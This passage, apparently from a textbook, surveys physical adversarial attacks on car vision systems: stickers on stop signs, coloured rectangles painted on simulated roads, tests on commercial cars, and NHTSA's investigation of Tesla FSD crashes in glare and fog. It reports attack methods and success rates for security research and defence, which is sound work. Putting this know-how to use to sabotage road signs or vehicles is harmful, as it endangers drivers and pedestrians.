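The pixel attacks described so far change a picture after the camera has taken it. On a road, an attacker is more likely to change an object, for example by putting stickers on a sign. The attacker then can't control the distance or angle from which a car's camera views the sign. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether an attack could work under those conditions.

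Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial examples were not a threat to object detectors on real roads. They photographed stop signs from a car and used three methods to alter 100 of the pictures so that the object detector YOLO would miss the sign. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from two distances and counted how many YOLO detected.

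| | From 0.5 metres | From 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Same method in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, a method that favours small changes | 34% | 33% |

The attack in many small steps cut detection by more than half from half a metre but made almost no difference from 1.5 metres, where the camera could no longer pick up the fine pattern. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car approaching an altered sign would read it correctly in most video frames.

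Their evidence was weaker than their title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs from the greater distance, so it was a poor detector even without an attack. When the researchers attacked a sign classifier instead, the fast gradient sign method worked better from farther away, probably because the patterns were coarser. It lowered recognition from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They had also designed each pattern for a single picture, without trying to make it work from several distances.

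Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues designed their patterns to work across a range of distances and angles. In the version of their paper published in 2018 as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, they report that black and white stickers on a real stop sign fooled a classifier in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

The sceptics' next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), pointed out that the classifier had received pictures already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign first, and it doesn't place its box exactly, so the pattern varies more from frame to frame. But two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported that they had fooled two standard detectors themselves, even with physical objects, although this took large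 changes. These experiments did not test the software of any car on sale.

### Patterns on the road surface

As with the taxiing aircraft, an attack on a car's steering has to keep working as the network corrects the car's course and the camera's view changes. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) therefore tested attacks in closed loop, with the network steering throughout.

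The researchers used 40 stretches of road in the CARLA simulator. A camera-only steering network could drive all of them without breaking a rule. An attack program then painted up to five coloured rectangles on the road, choosing their shapes, angles and colours to disturb the steering as much as possible. They scored each drive with penalty points, including 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting another vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

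With five rectangles, the average penalty was 6.65 points. It was 4.17 when the program designed the rectangles only for the car's normal path and ignored paths that drifted left or right. Planning for the car's corrections therefore made the attack considerably stronger.

The program designed the patterns for clear conditions at noon, but they also worked in other conditions. The average penalty was 5.87 under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at sunset. Large blocks of colour remain visible from most positions and in most light, whereas a printed stop-sign pattern can lose its effect within a metre.

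With one rectangle, an earlier gradient-free method did nearly as well as the gradient-based one (4.30 points compared with 5.20), but with five it fell behind (4.73 compared with 6.65). One rectangle has seven adjustable parameters and five have 35, which fits the general pattern that gradients become more useful as the number of parameters grows.

The comparison did not include randomly chosen rectangles, so it is unclear how much of the damage required a search. Some probably did not, since the runway marking that led the small taxiing network off the edge was not designed as an attack but was just as effective as one.

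### Sign attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs or both. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car. Because car makers keep their software secret, the researchers designed these using publicly available detectors and relied on the stickers also working on the cars.

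The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, driving past the sign three times for each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on detectors the attacks had not been designed for. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, in the original set-ups, so weak copies do not explain the difference.

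Both successful attacks fooled the same car's stop-sign recognition. One was the attack by Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, which had carried over only 18.9% of the time in their tests. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. An attack's results on public detectors were therefore a poor guide to which cars it would fool.

The researchers ran each combination only three times, so individual results are uncertain. The true success rate could be as low as about 37% where all three runs succeeded, and as high as about 63% where all three failed. They also drove at only 5 miles an hour, on a sunny rooftop car park. A slow approach gives a car more time to recognise the sign, so the attacks might work better at normal speeds.

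Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each one independently with probability p, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

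pⁿ.

If an attack must succeed at ten independent moments to hide a sign, one that works 90% of the time hides it on only 35% of approaches, and one that works 50% of the time hides it on about 0.1%. The true figures would be higher because neighbouring video frames resemble one another, so real moments are not independent. Even so, when Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50 to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the detector.

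Memory has the opposite effect on attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because these need to work only once. The chance of working at least once in n moments is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so over ten moments, an attack that works 10% of the time would succeed on 65% of approaches.

But memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. All six attacks failed on the one car that didn't keep the sign in memory, and the car that missed stop signs was one of the three that kept them in memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own software probably mattered at least as much.

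### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. Four cars had crashed in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged, and one of them had killed a pedestrian.

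By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. In several, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

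The regulator alleges that FSD fails to detect when its cameras are working badly, as in fog, and to warn the driver in time. Most of the scene tests in simulators count wrong answers, so they would not distinguish this defect from poor camera performance. A car that detected little in fog but identified the problem early could hand over to its driver safely.

Tesla has updated the system that detects poor visibility. It began the work in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported them.

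In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked Tesla for much of the evidence needed to establish causes. It requested the distances at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare; the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust; and counts of how often the system correctly or wrongly reported poor visibility. The letter set a deadline of 12 August and still called the defect "alleged". The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026).

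### What crash records can show about causes

The nine crashes show that real cars crash in the kinds of conditions that scene tests vary, but not that those conditions caused the crashes. Because the regulator selected crashes where visibility was poor, they cannot show whether poor visibility is more common in crashes than in ordinary driving. That would require knowing how far cars drive with FSD engaged in glare, fog and dust. In the July letter, the regulator asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not provide a crash rate for fog.

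An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash either. The letter counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, and the driver could have caused the crash in that time. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

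Sometimes it is unclear whether the system was even on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this. The public has even less information, because companies' reports to the regulator can be redacted. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much anyone can learn from the published versions.

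The best test of a suspected cause would be to replay the crash without it, much as Fremont and colleagues switched off the shadows on the simulated runway. Tesla's estimate that its update might have mattered in three of the nine crashes is a step toward such a test, but it comes from the company under investigation and concerns a software update rather than the removal of glare or dust. With the camera recordings, an engineer could reconstruct the scene in a simulator, remove the glare or dust, and see whether the car still crashed. The track experiment suggests that a reliable answer would take several simulations of each version of the scene.

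### Which attackers are realistic

Nothing in the regulator's documents suggests that an attacker played a part in any of the nine crashes. Security researchers still have reason to worry, because how easily someone can find a failure and cause it deliberately matters more to them than how rarely it occurs by chance. If only one pattern of dirt in a billion makes a car miss a stop sign, wear and weather will almost never produce it, but someone who finds it can print it and use it at any junction. The same pattern may also work on every car with the same software. The car that missed the altered stop signs in all three runs shows that an attacker may not need access to its software.

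Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accept that attackers matter but doubt that they would behave as most research on pixel attacks assumes. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and has no reason to keep the change small or to start from a picture that the network would have classified correctly. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues argue that papers on defences should state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and that most had instead studied abstract games with no link to a particular security threat.

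One reply is that stealth helps an attacker. Drivers will notice and report a missing sign, but they may ignore a few stickers for months. People would still stop at the altered sign, so the attack would affect only automated cars, and investigators might not suspect sabotage. Another reply is that the small budget was meant to set a minimum standard that researchers can measure, not to describe a real criminal. A network that fails against a weak attacker will also fail against a stronger one.

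The reply about stealth is a good reason to study physical attacks, but it does little to justify the small pixel budget, because the stickers that fooled a commercial car and the rectangles that misled the simulated one are plainly visible and far outside that budget. The argument for a minimum standard is stronger, but passing such a test is little evidence that a system can handle stickers or fog.

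Which defence makes sense also depends on what an attacker would realistically do. A car that checked its camera against a map of known stop signs could catch a sign that had been hidden by stickers, removed by a vandal or blown down by the wind. Training the network to resist small pixel changes would not help with the missing signs.
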